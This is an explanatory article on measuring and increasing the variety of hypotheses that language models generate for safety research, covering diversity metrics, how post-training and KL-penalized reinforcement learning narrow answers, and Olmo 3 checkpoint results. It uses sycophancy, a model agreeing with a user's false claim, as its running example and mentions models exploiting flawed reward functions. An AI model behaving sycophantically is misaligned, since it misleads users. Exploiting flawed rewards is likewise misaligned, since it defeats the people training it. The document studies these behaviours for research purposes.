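# Producing meaningfully different hypotheses from language models for safety research

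## What counts as a different hypothesis, and how variety is measured

AI safety researchers increasingly use language models as a source of ideas. When a model misbehaves, a researcher can ask another model for possible explanations. Before releasing a system, a company can ask for inputs likely to make it behave badly (this is red-teaming) and fix the weaknesses. Evaluators can ask for scenarios in which to test a model. One idea is rarely enough for these tasks, but asking one model many times tends to produce the same few ideas in different words.

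The reasons for wanting variety differ slightly between tasks. In red teaming and model testing, the aim is coverage, the share of a defined space of behaviours or failures that the tests have reached. A red team that finds a hundred phrasings of one trick has found one weakness, and the developer who patches it may still ship the others. Similarly, if a model passes five hundred variants of one test scenario, the results are evidence about only that scenario. In hypothesis generation, variety matters because several mechanisms often fit the same observations, which is the starting point of *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). For instance, infinitely many patterns of brain activity would produce the same electrical readings at the scalp, so a researcher with one explanation that fits doesn't yet know whether it is the right one.

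Whether any method delivers more variety depends on what one counts as a different answer, and researchers count in ways that can disagree badly.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Asking the same question twice can therefore produce different answers.

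Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If token i has score z(i), its probability at temperature T is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the figures become 91%, 7% and 2%, and at 2 they become 52%, 28% and 20%. Close to zero, the model picks the likeliest token nearly every time. Temperature acts on single tokens, though. It makes an unusual next word more likely, and an unusual next word need not lead to an unusual idea.

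The probabilities come from training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, match people's preferences and solve tasks. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows one family of models through three common stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; direct preference optimization, which pushes it towards the better of two answers; and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Post-trained models usually give less varied answers than the models they started from, partly because of the training data and partly because of the training objectives.

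Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times, with the same prompt and settings, and relying on the randomness in how it generates text for variety. The model does not see its earlier answers. This is the easiest way to get a list of ideas, so it is the natural baseline for more elaborate methods.

### Four levels of difference

The running example is a question that safety researchers work on: why does a model agree with a user's false claim? *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gives a simple case in which a user asks for the capital of France and adds that they think it is London. Models sometimes agree with such claims even when they would otherwise answer correctly, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy.

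Two answers to the question can differ only in wording. "Raters score agreeable answers higher, so training on their scores makes a model agreeable" and "Feedback from people who enjoy being right teaches a model to tell them they are" share few words but state the same hypothesis. The hypothesis is also old for this field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people comparing two responses are more likely to prefer the one that matches the user's views.

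Changing an answer's topic often doesn't change its hypothesis. One answer might describe a patient with a false belief about a drug and another a voter with a false belief about an election, but both might give the raters as the cause. Answers on the same topic can also contain different hypotheses. If one answer gives human raters as the cause and another gives an automated judge told to reward supportiveness, both are about training rewards, but they call for different repairs. The first calls for changing the raters or their instructions, and the second for rewriting the judge's grading rules.

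That is a difference in mechanism, meaning the cause an answer gives for the behaviour. A sharper pair comes from *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026). The usual explanation is that the model agrees because it seeks the user's approval. The paper instead proposes that the model gives too much weight to claims in its context (the text in front of it), including the user's.

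An experiment can separate these two accounts, so they also differ at the fourth level. If approval is the cause, agreement should depend on the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad took factual questions that four recent models answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer, varying only who made it. The models followed the false claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. The user's false claim had a similar effect when the models were told that only a private grader, and never the user, would see the answer.

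This is evidence against approval-seeking as the full explanation, at least for factual questions. The user still has some influence. The same models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) likewise reports more agreement after "I believe" than after "They believe". A defender of the approval hypothesis could also reply that a habit instilled by ratings could persist when there is nobody to please. The private-grader test is more informative about a model that adjusts to its audience than about one with a fixed habit. It took a concrete experiment to show that the two hypotheses may partly answer different questions, one about how training produced the behaviour and the other about how the behaviour works now.

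*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when the rater hypothesis should hold. Under light optimization, training towards a learned reward increases agreement with false claims if agreeing answers earn a higher reward, on average, than correcting ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether raters do prefer agreement. In three large datasets, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where the user was right. The paper found a clearer effect from placing a matching profile of the user just before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

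Safety research needs variety at the last two levels because repairs act on mechanisms. A laboratory with thirty wordings of the rater hypothesis would clean its preference data but might never look at the feature that feeds user profiles to the model. Even a confirmed explanation may not be the only one. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that in three small open models, a stated opinion and a bare "Are you sure?" act through different attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Disabling the heads involved in the response to stated opinions greatly reduced agreement with those opinions, but it would probably do little to change how the models respond to "Are you sure?"

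The fourth level is in one respect stricter than the third, because two proposals can name different mechanisms and still predict the same result for every test anyone can run. Having both then doesn't help the researcher decide what to do. "Conceptual diversity" will mean variety in the mechanism, claim or approach that answers propose, rather than in their wording. For hypotheses, the practical check is whether they predict different results for some experiment.

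What counts as different depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks into eight types and gives each its own standard. For example, solutions to a problem should differ in strategy and stories should differ in their creative elements, but answers to a question with one correct answer should not differ.

### Measuring variety

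Suppose repeated sampling returns ten answers to the running question. The proposed cause is human raters in eight answers, the over-weighting of claims in context in one, and the automated judge in one. How varied is the set?

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a decomposition from outside computer science that splits diversity into three properties. Variety, in the narrow sense, is the number of categories, which is three here. Balance is how evenly the answers are spread across those categories, and here they are spread unevenly. Disparity is how different the categories are from each other, and these are fairly close because two of the three concern training rewards. No common measure reports all three properties separately.

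The most direct measure needs someone, or some model, to label each answer with its mechanism. With shares p(i), one computes the Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i), and then its exponential. The result is the effective number: how many equally common ideas would give the same entropy. For shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1,

H = 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.639, and exp(0.639) ≈ 1.9.

Ten answers and three mechanisms amount to slightly fewer than two equally common ideas when measured by entropy, which is one of several possible measures. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) builds on what ecologists call Hill numbers, a family of effective numbers that differ in how much weight they give rare categories. The ten answers score 3 if every category present counts equally, however rare, and 1.5 under a version that favours common categories.

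Readers could take an effective number of 1.9 to mean that two ideas are about equally common, when the set has one dominant idea and two rare ones. The same problem arises with real data. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) labelled what 15 models compared time to when asked for a metaphor. Among the 617 responses that committed to one comparison, the effective number was 1.86, but 85% compared time to a river. Researchers should always report the most common idea's share alongside the effective number.

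The bigger weakness is that the measure depends on the labels. Merging "human raters" and "automated judge" into "training rewards" changes the split to 9 to 1 and the effective number to 1.4, even though the answers are unchanged. Labels can also fail to describe the text. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote their test prompts to fit a grid of 210 cells, each with an assigned persuasion tactic. When two automated judges read a sample without seeing the labels, both identified the assigned tactic as the dominant one in only 23% of cases.

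One way to measure variety without a fixed list of categories is to count the answers left after removing duplicates. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, treat two answers as equivalent unless a person who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. They labelled 1,000 pairs by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to sort ten answers per question into groups. The number of groups is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how evenly the answers are spread, so splits of 8, 1, 1 and 4, 3, 3 both count as three. It also rises with the number of answers sampled, so comparisons need equal sample sizes. The classifier matched the human label on only 79% of test pairs.

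Language models seem to judge variety better when they are told what counts as different. When Jain and colleagues gave a model a criterion for each type of task, its judgments correlated with human ones at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with roughly 0.8 for embedding distance and 0.6 to 0.7 for vocabulary comparison. The test covered only 105 pairs of answers. It also left out mathematical problem-solving, because the annotators didn't know enough mathematics, so it offers little direct evidence about technical hypotheses.

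Labelling is slow, so many researchers use embeddings instead. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and near 0 for vectors of unrelated texts. The average embedding distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs of answers.

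Average pairwise distance is popular but not very good. Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that it levels off as variety grows: with two, four and eight equally common and wholly dissimilar ideas, it approaches 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 respectively. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections whose true order of diversity they knew, and they advise against using this one. Its agreement with the true order was about half as high on real Wikipedia sentences as on simulated data.

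Friedman and Dieng's own measure, the Vendi Score, extends the effective number from labels to similarities. The score is exp(−Σ λ(i) ln λ(i)), where K is the table of similarities between all n answers and the λ(i) are the eigenvalues of K/n, which sum to 1, like shares. It ranges from 1 when all the answers are identical to n when they are wholly dissimilar. If answers with the same mechanism had similarity 1 and all others 0, the ten answers above would score 1.9, the same as with labels.

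Real similarities are very different from that. Among answers to the same prompt, Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical cosine of about 0.7 between answers that expressed different ideas, and an average of about 0.8 between answers from one model. Researchers disagree about how high a similarity must be to show that two answers share an idea. The following table uses those two figures for three invented sets of ten answers. In the first set, one mechanism appears in ten wordings, with a similarity of 0.8 for each pair. The other two sets repeat each mechanism word for word, with a similarity of 0.7 between different mechanisms.

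| Measure | One mechanism, ten wordings | Three mechanisms, split 8, 1, 1 | Three mechanisms, split 4, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average embedding distance | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Vendi Score | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Count after removing duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Effective number from labels | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

In an artificial example, the Vendi Score ranks ten rewordings of a single hypothesis above three evenly spread hypotheses. The formula works as designed, but it adds up dissimilarity between embeddings, and the embeddings reflect differences in phrasing. A similar result appeared when Schaeffer and colleagues changed the wording of their prompts. Under the strongest rewording, effective rank, a measure closely related to the Vendi Score, rose from 44 to 120 for the pooled responses. The effective number of labelled ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that chance could easily explain.

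The embedding model therefore matters as much as the formula. Su and colleagues found the Vendi Score among the better all-round measures, second to Graph Entropy. But individual measures behaved differently with different embedding models, and a model built to detect style could not measure variety of meaning. None of these models was built to detect whether two hypotheses about sycophancy imply different experiments.

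Older measures that count distinct words or phrases track differences in ideas even less closely. Karouzos and colleagues found a story-writing case where training made the vocabulary more varied, raising a score of this kind from 0.23 to 0.80, but made the stories more alike, with the average embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

Labelling by mechanism looks like the best of these options for comparing sets of safety hypotheses, if researchers also report the share under each label and the full labelling rules. Embedding scores are useful for screening large numbers of answers with little effort. Neither method has been validated much, and Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet validated a measure of variety in meaning at the scale researchers now use.

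### Why variety needs a measure of quality

A string of random tokens scores very well on most of these measures. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that creativity requires both novelty and value, because new ideas without value are arbitrary and valuable ideas without novelty are redundant.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about which model's output is more varied. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, asked models to write programs for 108 open-ended tasks. They counted a program only if it ran without error and returned a value on every test input, and they treated two programs as the same if their outputs matched. By embedding distance alone, a model without post-training looked the most varied, though very few of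 its programs worked. Models trained on preferences produced a larger number of distinct working programs, because many more of their programs worked, even though those programs were less varied among themselves.

Some of the apparent loss of variety after training is therefore a loss of wrong answers. To separate the two, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On a test of following checkable instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of that drop came from the disappearance of wrong answers.

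NoveltyBench combines variety and quality in a single score. A duplicate scores zero, a new answer scores its quality rating, and each later answer counts for slightly less than the one before. The smallest Llama model that Zhang and colleagues tested gave the most distinct answers of any model, 6.7 out of ten, but its combined score was 2.8. GPT-4o gave 2.9 distinct answers and scored 3.3. A combined score is useful for ranking, but it doesn't show whether variety or quality changed, and a researcher choosing a method will usually want to see both.

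*HypoSpace*, by Chen, Lin and colleagues, measures validity, uniqueness and recovery separately, using puzzles for which a computer can list every hypothesis that fits the observations. Validity is the share of answers that fit, uniqueness is the share that do not repeat an earlier answer, and recovery is the share of all fitting hypotheses that the model found. If the ten answers about sycophancy all fitted the evidence but gave only three distinct mechanisms, out of six that fitted, validity would be 100%, uniqueness 30% and recovery 50%. No such list exists for the real question, so nobody can compute recovery, and establishing validity takes an experiment for each mechanism.

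## Why training and sampling narrow a model's answers

Pretraining text contains many explanations of why people agree with claims they know to be false, so a pretrained model is likely to give some probability to most of the mechanisms a safety researcher would want to list. Post-training changes those probabilities and can make a good hypothesis so rare that a few hundred samples may not include it.

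### What training with a KL penalty aims at

Reinforcement learning starts from a reference model, usually a copy of the model as it stood before this stage. The model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and each training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward function this way, so developers often subtract a penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from the reference. If π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y and π_ref(y) is the reference model's, the usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

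KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. With R(y) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty, the quantity to maximize is

J(π) = Σ π(y)R(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The best possible π has an exact formula, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives a short derivation. Dividing by β and collecting everything under one sum gives

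J(π)/β = −Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))].

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide each term by it, which defines a proper set of probabilities:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes

J(π)/β = ln Z − KL(π‖π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so J is highest when π equals π*. At the optimum, an answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). For any two answers, Z cancels:

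π*(1)/π*(2) = [π_ref(1)/π_ref(2)] × exp[(R(1) − R(2))/β].

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to attribute sycophancy to human raters or to over-weighting claims in context, and the reward function scores the rater explanation 1 point higher. With β = 0.25, the rater explanation becomes exp(4), or about 55, times as likely as the context explanation, which falls from half of these answers to under 2%. The ratio would be 2.7 to 1 with β = 1 and about 22,000 to 1 with β = 0.1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that 0.001 is a common value for β. At that value, a gap of 0.1 points makes the higher-scoring answer more than 10^43 times as likely.

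This is the exact solution to the problem that the developer set, so more compute or a better optimizer would only bring the model closer to it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that the penalty "prevents mode collapse" because every answer that the reference model can give keeps a non-zero probability. This is mathematically true, but some of those probabilities can be so small that the answers are unlikely to appear in a thousand samples.

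A suitable β can keep two good answers with different rewards both likely, but the range of suitable values is narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a case where one good answer had a reward of 0.75 and another had a reward of 1.0 but was about one-seventh as likely under the reference model. The formula makes the two equally likely at β ≈ 0.132. At 0.15 the common answer is about 1.3 times as likely as the rare one, and at 0.10 the rare one is about 1.8 times as likely. At 0.01 the rare one is about ten billion times as likely. A developer would have to find a single β that works for every pair of good answers.

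Researchers disagree about which part of the training procedure narrows a model's answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the reward term, which the KL penalty only counteracts. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the direction in which divergence from the target is measured. KL(π‖π*) rises steeply when a model gives answers that the target nearly excludes, but much less when it leaves out answers that the target includes. A model that cannot match the target exactly may therefore settle on one part of it. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction matters less than people assume, because a flexible enough model can match its target, and under common settings the target itself is narrow. These accounts can be reconciled, since a real model could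 drop part of a target that was already narrow.

Direct preference optimization starts from the same formula, so the derivation covers it as well as reinforcement learning in the strict sense. But Lambert notes in the lecture slides that the result holds only when training includes the penalty, which some developers leave out.

### Equal rewards keep the old imbalance

Many training tasks have no reward gap between good answers. A correct solution to a maths problem earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, whatever the method. The exponential terms then cancel, leaving

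π*(1)/π*(2) = π_ref(1)/π_ref(2).

Suppose the reference model gives the rater hypothesis 40% of the time, the context hypothesis 2% of the time, and an answer the grader rejects the other 58% of the time. With a small β, training removes nearly all the rejected answers and leaves the two hypotheses at about 95% and 5%. The context hypothesis more than doubles its share, but the rater hypothesis is still 20 times as common, and would be for any choice of β.

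A request for a random day of the week is a simpler case, because all seven days are equally good answers. According to *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time. If training gave a reward of 1 for any valid day, the optimal model would still favor Wednesday.

GX-Chen and colleagues tried something similar with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. They asked it for a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs led the model to produce only one number. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start. When the researchers raised the reward for the rarer answer by the amount their formula gives, many runs kept both numbers. This is good evidence that the reward scheme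 was at least partly responsible for the loss of variety.

The collapse went further than the formula requires, however. At the optimum, 2 should have kept whatever share it had relative to 1, and no run should have come to prefer the rarer answer. Feedback during training probably explains part of the difference. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own adjustable score, a step of plain reward maximization changes that score in proportion to

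π(y) × (R(y) − average reward).

If two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 10%, training reinforces the more likely one three times as much per step, although both earn the same reward. A weak penalty does little to correct this, and chance early in training can make either answer the more likely one.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study this kind of feedback between whole solution methods. On a set of maths problems, they found that reinforcing one correct solution during training tended to reinforce others that used the same method, but had a weak or negative effect on solutions that used a different one. They prove that, under certain assumptions about learning rates and answer lengths, three common algorithms put nearly all the probability on one method. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent this once the reward gap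 between the two best methods is large enough relative to β.

The strength of that second result depends on what training can change. Suppose two methods are equally common in the reference model, one works 90% of the time and the other 70%, and β is 0.01. If training can only choose between methods, the gap in average reward is 0.2, and the optimum favors the better method by a factor of exp(20), or nearly 500 million to one. If training can also make the model produce only the successful attempts of each method, the optimum keeps both methods, in a ratio of about 9 to 7. Real training presumably falls between those cases. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly under five training recipes, including one with a KL penalty, so the tendency to concentrate can be strong in practice.

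### Raters may prefer familiar text

The data used in preference training is another possible source of imbalance. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that human raters favour familiar, easy-to-read text even when it is no better than the alternatives, which they call typicality bias. The idea draws on findings in psychology that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful.

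The paper models the reward as

R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y) + noise,

where R_true is the real usefulness of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. The reference model's probability stands in for familiarity, since pretraining teaches the model which text is common. Putting this reward into the formula for π* turns the bias term into exp(α ln π_ref(y)/β), which equals π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. The optimum is then proportional to

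π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(R_true(y)/β).

The bias increases the ratio between the probabilities of equally useful answers, which would otherwise stay the same. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1. In the earlier set of ten answers about sycophancy, the three mechanisms had shares of 80%, 10% and 10%. If all three were equally useful, this exponent would change their shares to 97%, 1.5% and 1.5%, and the effective number would fall from 1.9 to 1.2.

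Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, the response to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

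The bias seems real, but its estimated size is hard to apply to training. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so one can't simply put 0.57 into the exponent. Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. A clearly written one may be both more probable and more helpful, and a rater would be right to prefer it. The probability of a text also depends on its phrasing as well as its idea, so the test doesn't show whether raters would mark down a hypothesis that describes an unusual mechanism in plain, familiar prose.

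If typicality bias does matter, collecting more ratings of the same kind won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias, because the raters have it.

Supervised fine-tuning works differently because it has no reward. Narrow examples should produce a narrow model, but the method does not inherently narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models were less varied than the data they should match and others were more varied, depending on the model and dataset. Fine-tuning could bring both kinds of model closer to the data.

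### Why more samples and a higher temperature help so little

Take an idea that makes up 5% of the reference model's answers and scores 1 point below the other 95%. With β = 0.25, the optimum cuts its share to about 0.1%. The chance that n independent samples all miss an idea with probability 0.001 is

(1 − 0.001)^n,

which is 37% for 1,000 samples. A researcher who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once needs about 3,000 samples. Before training, 59 would have been enough. The cost is also more than computing time, because somebody or some model has to sort through 3,000 answers, nearly all of them repeats, to notice the new one.

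Raising the temperature is a simpler fix, but it may leave the most common idea dominant. Suppose temperature could act directly on ideas, and three ideas had shares of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. At a temperature of 2, each share becomes proportional to its square root, giving about 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. The leading idea still accounts for most answers, and the effective number of ideas rises only from 1.8 to 2.6. Very rare ideas would gain proportionally more. A fourth idea with a share of 0.001 would rise to about 0.02, which is a worthwhile increase.

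Temperature affects every token, and most of the vocabulary is wrong at any given point in a sentence, so a higher temperature also makes errors more likely. Suppose a step has one sensible token and 50,000 useless ones, each with a probability of one in 100 million at a temperature of 1. The useless tokens together then have a 0.05% chance of being sampled. That chance rises to about 3% at a temperature of 1.3 and 83% at 2. At 1.3, an answer with 100 such steps would avoid every useless token only about 3% of the time. Real distributions are less tidy, but they also have long tails of unlikely tokens.

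Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this problem across 14 models in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. In some tests, they took a partly written answer, tried many possible next tokens, let the model complete the text after each one, and had a judge model decide whether the result was acceptable. Acceptable tokens were scattered far down the probability ranking, mixed with unacceptable ones. Raising the temperature shifts probability from the top of the ranking to this mixture, so much of it goes to unacceptable tokens. Software can discard every token below some rank before sampling, but any cutoff either removes acceptable tokens or keeps unacceptable ones. Larger models did only slightly better.

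The losses also build up over the length of an answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for an idealized case in which every valid token ranks above every invalid one and probabilities fall by a constant factor from one rank to the next. If a user tolerates almost no errors, each position where the answer could branch cuts the effective share of valid answers by roughly half or more, so after ten such positions about a thousandth or less remains. They also asked a small Olmo 3 model for random digits, a task where they could compute the probability of every valid sequence. The trade-off between validity and variety worsened steadily as the sequences grew from two digits to four.

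These tests cover tokens, digits and short continuations, and a theorem about token rankings does not measure how many hypotheses are lost. One mildly encouraging result came from sampling only from tokens already judged valid, for just the first two steps. The average embedding distance between outputs was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary filter. The spread across cases was large, but the difference suggests that models still contain alternatives that ordinary sampling rarely reaches. A different prompt might reach some of them.

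### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The formulas describe the end point of an idealized training process. Studying real post-training requires copies of a model saved at each stage, and the developers of Olmo 3 published theirs. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these checkpoints, all with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, stories and contested moral questions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

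The checkpoints belong to three lines that share a base model. The Think line was trained first with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other models, then with direct preference optimization, and finally with reinforcement learning. The Instruct line went through the same three stages with examples from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The table shows how average embedding distance changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's value.

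| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi Score, another measure of variety, fell from about 3.4 effective modes in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. On a set of school maths problems it ended at 1.3, so 16 answers had hardly more variety than a single answer.

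Answers narrowed more in meaning than in wording. The stories mentioned earlier grew more alike as their vocabulary grew more varied, and the same pattern appeared on questions about contested values. There, the finished Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.24 to 0.74, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09. Varied phrasing normally increases embedding distance, so the fall is more convincing evidence that the answers grew closer in meaning.

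Even so, the number of positions taken may not have fallen. Karouzos and colleagues also ran a classifier that detects whether one text contradicts another. On those same questions, the Think model's answers still contradicted each other more than they agreed. The Instruct model's answers contradicted each other less. The Think model's contradictions might reflect several real viewpoints or just inconsistency, and the researchers could not determine which.

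Some of the lost variety was mistakes, as the earlier figures for instruction-following and short programs showed. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 57 to 64% of the drop in variety remained on maths, but less than 10% remained on a second set of programming problems. Post-training mostly removed errors from that second set, whereas for instruction-following it mostly removed correct alternatives. Nobody can separate correct answers from mistakes in this way for the stories or the contested questions, which are closer to hypothesis generation. Judges preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so some of the variety lost there was probably bad writing.

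The RL-Zero results do not easily fit a simple reading of the theory. Reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 had no KL penalty, which amounts to setting β to zero. Under the formula, all the probability would then go to the highest-scoring answers, yet these models kept 93% of the base model's variety. The most likely explanation is that training stopped well short of the optimum. RL-Zero models answered only 50 to 61% of the school maths problems correctly on the first try, compared with 93% for Think, and part of their variety came from making different errors. However, more training steps did not obviously narrow them. On the eight tasks outside reasoning and code, a maths version trained for longer was about as varied as the original, and a code version trained for longer was more varied.

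### What comparing checkpoints can show about cause

Comparing checkpoints shows when variety changed in one family of models, but it gives much weaker evidence about why. The Think and Instruct lines differ in how many sources their examples came from, but also in the kind of examples and in whether the models write out their reasoning. The Instruct line's supervised fine-tuning also started from the Think line's fine-tuned checkpoint rather than from the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of its variety, and the Instruct fine-tuning typically recovered about 40% of the loss. The −38 in the table is therefore the combined result of two rounds of fine-tuning.

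The small effect of preference optimization in the Think line is similarly hard to interpret. The method may reduce variety only slightly, or the model may have had little variety left to lose. In the Instruct line, where the model entered that stage with more variety, the same method reduced it by 23 points.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether written-out reasoning causes the narrowing by making the Think models answer without it. They conclude that this restored no variety and that the narrowing lies in the model's weights. Their figures support that for most tasks. For summaries of online posts, though, the average distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 without the reasoning, close to the base model's 0.35. Summary quality also fell sharply, so the extra variety may not have been very useful, but "no recovery" is too strong. The test also covers only one change to how the models answer,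 so it doesn't show what other prompts could do.

Karouzos and colleagues write in some places that the point of collapse "co-varies" with the training data, and in others that the data determine the collapse. Their design supports only the first claim. A direct test would fine-tune copies of a single checkpoint, some on examples from two source models and others on the same number of examples from ten, keep everything else the same, and repeat the runs with different random seeds. Karouzos and colleagues list direct tests of the training data as future work.

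## What repeated answers and AI research ideas contain

Few developers publish checkpoints like those used in the Olmo 3 comparison. For most models, researchers have to ask the same question many times and compare the responses to see how varied they are.

### One dominant metaphor and many rare ones

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Artificial Hivemind*. They assembled Infinity-Chat, a set of about 26,000 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations. About 15% of the questions ask for ideas or brainstorming. They put 100 of the questions to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each question from each model at a temperature of 1. The paper covers 25 of the models in detail.

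A model's 50 answers to the same question were usually similar, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote identical sentences. Putting a question to several models may therefore add less variety than a researcher expects.

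The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

The time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues labelled, from 15 newer models, don't fit that description. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% mentioned a river, and no second cluster of similar size appeared. Some answers contained several comparisons, with 18.4% mentioning a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver. Another 33 comparisons were less common. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. Two-dimensional plots can easily mislead here because they captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the new data. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* refers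 more cautiously to "two visually prominent regions" of the plot.

After the correction, one idea dominates more than the original description suggests, but models also produce alternatives without special prompting. A different prompt might make those alternatives more common, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the request raised some measures of variety. Much of the tail of less common comparisons came from five of the 15 models, which often listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in answers that gave more than one.

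Time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Across all twelve, the most common idea made up about 48% of the classifiable answers.

The two papers also differ on what a similarity of 0.8 means. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to different questions, which was 0.1 to 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic, a vocabulary and often a format, so they will be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas. They found that between 20% and 32% of those pairs were above 0.8, depending on how they separated the ideas, so two answers can exceed that threshold even if one uses a river metaphor and the other a thief metaphor.

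The models still repeat ideas after this adjustment, though less than the first comparison implied. In the original study, 61% of same-question pairs exceeded 0.8 even under a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

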